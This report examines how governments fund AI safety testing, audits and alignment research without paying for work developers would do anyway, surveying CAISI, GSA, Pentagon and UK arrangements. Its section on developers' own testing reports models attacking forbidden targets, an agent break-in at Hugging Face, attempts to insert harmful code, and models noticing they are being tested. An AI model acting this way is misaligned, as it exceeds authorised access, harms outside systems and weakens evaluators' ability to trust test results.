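# How governments pay for AI safety evaluations, audits and alignment research, and how to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway

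## What governments buy, and what counts as baseline activity

Governments want the companies that build the most advanced AI systems to test those systems for dangers, allow outside inspection, and study how to keep AI under control. They can require this work by law, ask for it, or pay for it. Because the companies already do a good deal of it for their own reasons, public money can end up funding work that would have happened anyway. The same problem arises with subsidies for other kinds of company research, which governments have provided on a large scale since the years after the Second World War. Most of the useful theory and evidence comes from those subsidies.

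### The parties and the work

The work involves three parties: a government that funds it, a developer and an evaluator. A developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or inspects the company. Governments sometimes act as evaluators too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test models. Developers also run many tests on their own models without outsiders.

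Most of what a government might pay for falls into four categories. One is evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether a user can talk it out of refusing a request.

An audit is an outside examination of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's information security, the AI systems it uses only internally, and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its models. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches the first level,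 and the top two are not yet feasible. Audits at higher levels cost more.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It ranges from refining training methods that developers already use to exploratory work such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

The last item is access. An evaluator who sees only the public product can miss a lot, and a fuller examination may need the model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A government may therefore want to buy better terms of access as well as more testing.

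### Why a government would pay

The usual case for subsidising research, which goes back to the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow around 1960, is that knowledge is a public good, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to stop others from using it. A company that pays for research therefore bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit, so it does less research than would be best for society. Cunningham, Gök and Laredo (2012) restate this argument in their review of research and development (R&D) subsidies, *The Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*.

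Safety research fits this description fairly well. A developer that finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model pays for all the failed attempts along the way, and once it publishes, its rivals can copy the method. The public gains from fewer accidents at every company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such research "essentially a public good" and suspects that exploratory safety work is in short supply. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and the article argues for compulsory insurance, but it also treats public grants as essential.)

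The victims of an AI failure are also often outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system used to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim bears costs that never enter the developer's accounts. Competition also pushes developers to underinvest in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a familiar mechanism and builds on earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of being first can weaken safety incentives.

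None of this implies that a developer left alone would do nothing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency pays for it in reputation or penalties. An agency's cost per unit of business is

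$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, $a$ is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, $b$ sets how much accidents add, and $\beta$ describes how easily the model learns to avoid them. Each extra batch of data helps, but by less than the batch before.

In the basic version of the model, the provider suffers no direct loss from accidents but still invests in safety, because the agencies will pay more for access to a safer AI model. However, the provider invests before bargaining over fees, and the agencies keep part of the gain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy also finds that competition generally drives the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, so underinvestment is not universal even within the model.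 The analysis is theoretical and covers everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice. It does not cover catastrophic risks, for which the share of harm falling on outsiders is presumably largest.

Still, the result suggests that a developer will do some safety work out of self-interest, and the government wants to pay only for the rest. A provider would buy the early, most profitable batches of safety data itself, so a general payment for "safety data" is liable to cover those first. Trout draws a similar line within alignment research. Firms have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, without needing a subsidy, and it remains central to their products. The argument for paying is much stronger for exploratory work whose benefits the developer cannot keep.

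### The instruments

A government has roughly six ways to go about it:

- A procurement contract is a purchase. Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a federal agency must use one when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's own direct benefit or use.
- A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, and the agency expects no substantial part in carrying it out. Where the agency does expect to take a substantial part, US law calls the arrangement a cooperative agreement.
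- An other transaction agreement is a US federal agreement outside ordinary procurement rules. Agencies often use it for prototypes.
- A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill according to how much it spends on qualifying work. The company picks the projects.
- A purchasing preference favours suppliers that meet a safety condition when the government buys AI for its own use. Brundage and colleagues recommend going further and writing audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strictest ones in fields such as health and defence.
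- An unpaid agreement involves no fee. The developer opens a model to a body such as CAISI, and each side bears its own costs.

The choice affects how much the government should worry about paying for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a ministry needs a test report to decide whether its staff may use a model. Even if the developer had already planned the same test, the ministry gets something for its money, because without the contract it might never have seen the results. A grant or tax credit gives the government no such return. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, classes grants and subsidies as transfers, which move money from payer to recipient and do not in themselves make society as a whole better or worse off. Any benefit therefore has to come from what the recipient does differently because of the money.

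### Additionality

That difference is called additionality, the part of the paid-for work that happens only because of the payment. Baseline activity is the safety work the developer would do without the payment, whether to please customers, obey the law or protect its reputation.

Suppose a developer plans to spend $7 million on safety evaluations. A government then pays it $10 million for such work, and the total spent on evaluations rises to $12 million. The payment added $5 million of work, so the government paid two dollars for each dollar of added work. The other $5 million replaced the developer's own spending, which fell from $7 million to $2 million. Economists call this replacement of private spending with public money crowding out.

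With no crowding out, the developer would have still spent its own $7 million and done $17 million of work in total. If the government can make sure that the developer spends the full $10 million payment on evaluations, the total cannot fall below $10 million, so the payment adds at least $3 million of work. A $6 million payment on the same terms could add nothing, because it is less than the developer already planned to spend and could in principle replace the developer's own money.

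Under the Green Book, the crowded-out $5 million is a transfer rather than a loss to society. A safety institute with a fixed budget still has good reason to care, because it could have spent the money on evaluations that nobody was planning to do.

The calculation depends heavily on how much the developer had planned to spend, which isn't on the invoice. Had it planned to spend $4 million, the payment would have added $8 million of work, at $1.25 per added dollar. Had it planned to spend $11 million, the payment would have added $1 million, at $10 per added dollar. The accounts show $10 million paid and $12 million of work done in all three cases, so the government usually can't tell which one applies, though the developer can.

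Using last year's spending to estimate what a developer would have spent this year without the payment can be misleading. Suppose a developer spent $5 million last year, would have spent $7 million this year without the payment, and spends $12 million with it. A comparison with last year credits the payment with $7 million of new work, when the true figure is $5 million. This method overstates the effect of subsidies on developers whose safety teams are already growing.

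Asking rejected applicants what happened to their projects can sometimes give a rough idea of the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues describe an evaluation of an Austrian industrial research fund in which 15 to 22% of rejected firms said their projects had gone ahead unchanged. The evaluation could not show how many of the projects the fund did finance would also have gone ahead without its support.

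A government that pays the evaluator directly can still end up funding work that would have happened anyway. If the developer was about to hire the same evaluator for the same audit, the government's fee replaces the developer's and no additional auditing takes place. Government payment may make the audit more independent, which could be worth paying for.

### Changes that spending does not show

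Much of the research on subsidies measures money because it is the easiest thing to count. Cunningham and colleagues separate three measures. Input additionality is extra spending or staff, output additionality is extra results, such as new products, and behavioural additionality is a lasting change in how the firm works. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* likewise advises examining how public funding changes the conduct and direction of research as well as the amount.

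In most of the programme evaluations that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, the supported projects would not have happened without support, or would have been slower, shallower or less technically sophisticated. The evidence was more convincing for young and small firms, so it may not apply to the largest AI developers.

If a developer would spend $7 million on evaluations with or without public money, a payment could still change when the tests happen. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and UK AISI found safety problems in pre-release testing, which developers fixed before release. The same tests run a month after release might have cost as much and protected fewer people. A payment could also fund deeper audits, for example ones that go beyond company documents to staff interviews and training records.

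Government funding could shift the work to more independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest inside developers, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. Funding could also secure publication of the results. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result, and a duty to publish changes that while requiring little extra testing.

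Each of these has its own baseline. For example, a government could pay a developer to finish testing before launch when the developer had always planned to do so. Behavioural additionality in the strict sense also requires a lasting change, so buying a single early test falls short of it. Cunningham and colleagues found only two studies that had tried to measure whether the effects of subsidies persisted.

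### Bad work and mislabelled work

A government may also pay for poor work, which is easy to confuse with paying for work that would have happened anyway. For example, an evaluator might run a careless test and miss a dangerous ability that the model has. Such a test can be additional, meaning that nobody would have run it without the money, and still be worthless. Governments can address this problem by checking the quality of the work.

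A developer may also bill for capability work (research that mainly makes a model more powerful or useful) as safety work. In that case, the government needs a tighter definition of what it will pay for and someone able to apply it.

Even when the tests are excellent and correctly labelled, and an inspector can account for every hour, a government can still be paying for work the developer would have done anyway. RLHF shows how one project can raise more than one of these problems. Tsoy counts it among the methods that make models less toxic and more likely to refuse to help with misconduct, while Trout points out that it is central to the systems developers sell. A government that paid for more of it would have to ask whether the work was really about safety and, if so, whether the developer could have brought its product to market without it.

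## Agreements now in force and who pays under them

Developers receive very little public money for safety work. In the United States, they let government testers examine their models, apparently for no fee. The largest announced federal payments to developers come from Pentagon agreements for military uses of AI. Britain has a substantial fund for alignment research, but the money is meant for independent researchers, and OpenAI has paid into it.

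### Testing by CAISI

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute gained access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It also agreed with each company to research jointly how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to each company.

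CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for evaluations before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse requests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

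It is a little unclear which deals CAISI renegotiated. NIST says only that CAISI revised "previously announced partnerships" to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the deals with those three companies as renegotiated. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. All five companies therefore seem to have had agreements in force in May 2026.

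Neither NIST announcement mentions a payment in either direction or gives a figure for the staff time that developers must supply. Each side probably covers its own costs, but the announcements only summarise the agreements and don't confirm this.

Access still costs the developer money, because it has to prepare the version with the safeguards removed, keep it running and answer the testers' questions. For a classified test, it may also need staff with security clearances. Access is presumably fairly cheap for a developer that already maintains such a version for its own testing.

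The published terms do not distinguish between tests a developer had already planned and those it hadn't. This matters less when the developer receives no fee, because the public cost is mostly CAISI's own staff and computing. CAISI could still repeat a test the developer has already run, though a repeat has some value because CAISI, unlike the developer, has no product to launch. Tests that draw on classified knowledge are probably the least likely to have happened anyway, because a company would struggle to run them alone.

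A government that began paying for ordinary pre-release access might get little for its money. Developers have already taken part in dozens of evaluations with no announced fee, so they would probably give this access anyway. Payment would make more sense for things developers have been reluctant to give.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval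 before release.

The length of that period was in dispute. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. A developer that wanted 14 days is unlikely to volunteer 90, so a government that paid for the longer period would probably get testing time it would not otherwise have had. The extra time could also be very expensive. If it delayed a launch, the developer would want compensation for lost sales, and it would know far better than the government how large those losses were.

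The order offers developers no payment for access. Its one provision on grants gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether any existing federal programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The order does not exclude large AI developers from applying, or require any check on whether an applicant would have built the tool without a grant. Some applicants might have, because companies will pay for software that finds security flaws.

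The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework for access. It was still unpublished on 9 September 2026, when 28 organisations, as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked the president to release it. They argued in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Until it is published, outsiders can't check whether it contains fees, reimbursement or commitments of staff time.

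Developers may have other reasons to cooperate. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. If continued sales to the government are part of what developers get in return for access, that access is not entirely free to the public, even though developers don't bill for it.

The order has also prompted a proposal to pay evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Agencies would still make the final decision.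 The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

### The Scale AI agreement

Before it became CAISI, the US AI Safety Institute also made an agreement with an evaluator, Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models as well. The two agreed to develop new tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale run the tests on their models and choose whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad.

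Scale's announcement gives no payment terms. The institute might pay Scale, developers might pay for each test, or Scale might cover some of the cost itself to attract customers. Scale argues that the arrangement saves the government from building its own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive.

Under this arrangement, a developer can withhold a bad result, so the government helps design the tests without any guarantee of seeing the results. If the government later subsidised the tests, requiring developers to share every result might be more valuable than funding more tests, particularly if developers were already paying for the tests themselves.

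### Testing as a condition of sale

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, has written testing rights into its terms for buying AI. Under the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), the government could run automated tests on an AI system at any time, using its own benchmarks, to check for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing. The contractor had to supply the tools and interfaces for the tests. The government could keep its benchmarks secret, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to pass them.

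The draft contained no separate fee for any of this. A contractor would presumably recover the cost through its overall price, so the public would pay for the testing but nobody could see how much. A developer that already sells automated access to its models probably wouldn't need to charge much more.

These tests are narrower than CAISI's. They cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the tester sees a finished product with its safeguards in place. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported in March 2026 that CAISI would help GSA choose benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. A GSA spokesman did not answer questions about whether the results would be public.

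Under the March draft, GSA could also ask contractors for "existing commercial documentation" sufficient to show compliance. This included system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, limitations and test results, and accounts of how the contractor tests for bias. GSA would benefit from work that contractors had already done without commissioning it again. This is sensible for a buyer, although it produces no new safety research.

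GSA (2026) published a revised draft of its AI clause in June and received more than 75 comments. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A common objection was that the draft placed duties on companies that had no power to carry them out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which speaks for federal contractors, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on or use someone else's model and can't force the developer to reveal how its system reached an answer or to change its standard terms. The group wanted GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

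It is hard for governments to get safety work out of developers through purchasing when they buy from an intermediary. Suppose an agency buys a document-search tool from a small software firm that pays a developer for access to its model. The agency can demand safety information from the firm, but the firm may be one of the developer's thousands of customers and have very little influence over it.

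The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also asked GSA to protect a contractor's ownership of work it develops with its own money after the contract begins, an issue that resembles the baseline problem. The June draft recognised ownership of "pre-existing" material, which left the status of this later work uncertain. GSA largely agreed to the request. According to an October alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final definition covers material that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that contractors keep ownership of their existing commercial products and methods even if they enhance them while carrying out the contract.

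These provisions settle who owns the earlier work, but they don't prevent the government from paying for it. A contractor could deliver a safety test that it designed two years ago, charge for it under the contract, and keep ownership of the design.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause came into force on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It generally does not cover a contractor's internal office use of AI. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of commercial contracts on 6 November, according to the Wiley alert.

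The government kept its right to run automated tests. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order toward decommissioning the system, which is probably a smaller threat to most contractors than losing the sale.

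Conditions of sale can also work against a developer's own safety policies. The March draft barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the company's discretionary policies. It also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". FedScoop wrote that this wording echoed a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had led to a governmentwide ban on the company.

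### Pentagon agreements with developers

The Pentagon has offered developers far more money than any of the safety arrangements involve. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. All four are two-year prototype deals made as other transaction agreements, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon will spend the full $800 million only if it takes up every option.

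The money is for new uses of AI. GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities* describes the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with limited supervision. Anthropic says in its announcement that it will prototype "frontier AI capabilities that advance U.S. national security".

These projects probably include some safety testing, since a military customer has good reason to check that a system is reliable. But none of the public descriptions gives a separate figure for it, so counting the full $800 million as safety spending would be misleading.

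The announcements also don't explain how the Pentagon separates new development from products the companies were already building for commercial customers. The Pentagon gets a prototype for its own use either way, but it could overpay if most of it is an existing product with small changes.

Anthropic's agreement may no longer be operating as planned, given the governmentwide ban that FedScoop reported in March 2026. These deals show that the US government can pay AI developers flexibly and is willing to do so. An agency authorized to sign such agreements could use one to buy alignment research, with safety results as the deliverable, but it would have to work out what the developer was going to do anyway.

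### British funding

Britain's main fund for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI created to support independent researchers around the world. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts its total at more than £27 million (about $36 million at the announcement's exchange rate), from public, philanthropic and industry sources. That is less than a fifth of the ceiling on one Pentagon agreement. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing resources and expert support. The topics range from cryptography and game theory to cognitive science.

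OpenAI, an AI developer, contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to this government programme, roughly a fifth of the fund. OpenAI says that its money lets the fund support more already-vetted proposals in the current round and does not influence how the fund selects projects.

If the fund would otherwise have turned those proposals down for lack of money, the contribution pays for additional research. But it could also replace money that OpenAI would have given to outside researchers in another way, or make other donors feel less need to give.

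The fund seems well placed to avoid paying for what developers already do. OpenAI argues that developers are best suited to research that requires their most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It sees a role for outsiders in theoretical and exploratory work that may not fit any company's plans, which is close to Trout's case for public grants. But a recipient such as a university group might have pursued the same idea with another grant, and the fund would need to ask about that separately.

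### How rare direct payment is

None of these arrangements includes a publicly announced payment to a developer specifically for evaluations, audits or alignment research. The closest are possible grants for vulnerability detection under the executive order and any safety testing involved in the Pentagon's prototypes. Secrecy around the order's framework makes it hard to rule out payments in unpublished agreements, but direct payment to developers for safety work appears to be very rare.

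The published terms also contain no rule that reduces payment for work that was already planned. GSA's clause comes closest because it covers existing documents and ownership, but it provides no way to exclude earlier work from the price. Governments therefore have almost no experience of how AI developers change their own safety spending when they receive public money.

| Type of arrangement | Example | Who pays | What the government gets |
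|---|---|---|---|
| Paid developer | Pentagon prototype agreements | Defense Department, up to $200 million per company | Military AI prototypes, with no separate sum for safety |
| Paid evaluator or researcher | Alignment Project | Public, philanthropic and industry backers, including OpenAI | Independent alignment research |
| Evaluator, payer unclear | Scale AI agreement | No public terms | Jointly designed tests, with results only if developers share them |
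| Unpaid access | CAISI agreements | Apparently each side covers its own costs | Testing before and after release, often with safeguards reduced |
| Unpaid access | Executive Order 14409 | No payment in the order; framework unpublished as of 9 September 2026 | Up to 30 days of early access |
| Condition of sale | GSA clause | The buyer, probably through the contract price | The right to test a purchased model and suspend its use |

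## The safety work developers do without government payment

Developers receive so little public money that nearly all the safety work they do now is baseline activity. The system cards they publish with new models are the main public record of this work. Recent cards describe a lot of testing by the companies and a fair amount by outsiders, who often have only a few days to do it. Laws and public pledges make some of this work harder to drop, although developers have abandoned safety commitments before.

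### Tests inside the companies

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable widely released model, which came out on 3 September 2026. Some of the tests it reports follow from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests under a similar policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These tests cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions in ways that could do serious damage.

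| Area | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; predicting experimental results | Ability to help make known or novel weapons |
| Hacking | Four public benchmarks, two in-house ones, and supervised attacks on a real browser and operating system | Five evaluations of Claude Opus 5, two of them on public benchmarks that OpenAI also uses |
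| AI research | Fixing real research bugs, speeding up chip code, training small models | Ability to automate AI research and development |
| Misalignment | Planted temptations; a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks | Alignment assessment |
| Resistance to misuse | Automated and human attempts to defeat the safeguards | Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards; a live bug bounty |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets levels of dangerous ability at which the company plans to add protections. Google has published less detail about its tests. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, contrasts Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with a 150-page system card from Anthropic. A short card gives a government less information about a company's testing, though it doesn't prove that the company did little.

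The public benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic both run are ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic added ExploitGym in July 2026. A government that paid either company to run them now would get nothing new, so a developer that runs neither would be a better candidate for funding.

Some of this work takes considerable effort. For Astra's biology tests, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists, which made it unlikely that the model had seen the answers in training. It also surveyed 14 experts to help decide what scores should cause concern. In automated red-teaming, OpenAI used AI systems to attack the model and find ways around its safeguards. One portion of that testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. OpenAI calls the figure partial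 because it leaves out the computing used by the attacking systems.

If each chip rents for $1.50 an hour, that portion would cost about $300,000. A grant of that size seems unlikely to change whether a company as large as OpenAI runs the tests.

Lists of tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI described four in-house hacking evaluations in its GPT-5.5 system card. By September it had retired three of them, two because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. If a government had signed a one-year contract in April for all four, OpenAI would have kept running tests it no longer found useful. Those runs would have been additional, because OpenAI would otherwise have stopped them, but nearly worthless.

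The baseline can also rise suddenly after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model an extremely hard authorised target and places an easier, forbidden one nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI finished the evaluation within about two months, so a government that offered to fund such a test in August would probably have paid for work already under way.

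### Tests by outsiders

Developers already give outsiders access to models before release. For Astra, the testers included UK AISI, Apollo Research (which looks for deception by AI models), SecureBio (biology), Irregular (hacking), Gray Swan (attacks hidden in web pages and documents) and four private red-teaming firms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. For its June models, Anthropic reported that testing by the nonprofit METR was consistent with its own finding that the model was still much worse than Anthropic's engineers at AI research. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that UK AISI had received early access and that Apollo and other firms had assessed the model.

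Much outside testing would therefore happen anyway too, but it can find problems that similar in-house tests miss. UK AISI ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

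OpenAI's own test with a forbidden target had found no attacks. The two setups differ, and Astra often considered that UK AISI's exercise might be a simulation, so it is unclear how the model would behave on the real internet. Still, a second evaluator using a different design found something important that the first test hadn't, which is a good reason to pay for some overlap between evaluations.

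Outside evaluators have been particularly short of time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

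Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. At the highest effort setting, 50.6% of samples mentioned that the model might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short access period, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

An extra three weeks of access would probably add more than another short test, because developers have shown little sign of offering the extra time unpaid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", so a government would have to get the developer to agree to the longer period as well as pay for evaluators' staff.

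### Pledges

In September 2026 developers promised to go further. Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first embedded partnership of its kind, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. (Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to businesses, which raises a question about its independence.)

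On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord. Their companies are to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

It is a little unclear how much the accord raises the baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic work with several outside evaluators and might argue that they already meet part of the pledge. But most of those evaluators test models, while the accord refers to a company's safety practices, which could include how it decides on releases.

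A government could treat a pledge as a change in the odds that the work will happen anyway. Suppose it pays a fee $F$ that guarantees an audit, and there was a probability $p$ that the developer would have commissioned the same audit without payment. The expected cost per additional audit is

$$\frac{F}{1-p}$$

If a government pays $1 million for an audit that the developer had a 50% chance of doing anyway, each audit that would not otherwise have happened costs $2 million on average. If a pledge raises that chance to 80%, the cost rises to $5 million for an equally useful audit. The same money might achieve more with a smaller developer that made no pledge.

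### Legal duties

Work that the law already requires should almost certainly happen without government payment, at least if the authorities enforce the law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. A European government that paid a developer for adversarial testing in general would therefore mostly be paying for work the law already requires, but paying for an outside evaluator could still add work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

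Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Anthropic ran its June tests under both its voluntary policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework written to comply with SB 53. Where the policy and the framework overlap, the law may not have caused much new testing, but it makes the existing testing harder to abandon.

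From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, so paying them to do either after that date would have little effect. Before paying for an audit, a government would also need to check whether other state laws, such as Illinois SB 315, require it.

In 2025, a California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Another, SB 813, as introduced, offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their models. If a state offered that protection and also paid for certification, some of the money would go to developers who would have paid for certification themselves to get the protection.

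Paying for work the law requires can make sense if the government gets it earlier or in more depth. Suppose a law requires an annual audit from 2028, and an audit based on company documents would satisfy it at a cost of $1 million. A government that pays the $1 million in 2028 gets an audit that would have happened anyway. If it pays in 2027, it may get one a year early. In 2028, it could instead offer $400,000 to add staff interviews and a review of training records. If the developer had no plans to include them, the full $400,000 pays for extra work.

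A developer might also skip safety work that the law requires, in which case a payment could technically fund work that would not otherwise have happened. Enforcement is probably a better response than a subsidy, which would reward companies that had ignored their duties.

At the federal level, audits of this kind are still a proposal. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It provides for licensed private organisations to audit whether a developer complies with the Act and whether its safety framework is adequate. The draft defines a "frontier developer" as one that has begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue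 is a "large frontier developer".

The draft shouldn't count as part of the baseline until Congress passes something like it, although some companies may start preparing for it. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models. If that section replaced state duties with federal ones, a government would have to work out the legal baseline again.

### Commitments that developers dropped

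The safety work that developers do voluntarily can also shrink. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the share the team received at 1 to 2%. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because the promise referred to OpenAI's computing power in 2023 and the later figure could be a share of a larger total. Still, the gap is too wide for the pledge to have been a good guide to what OpenAI would do.

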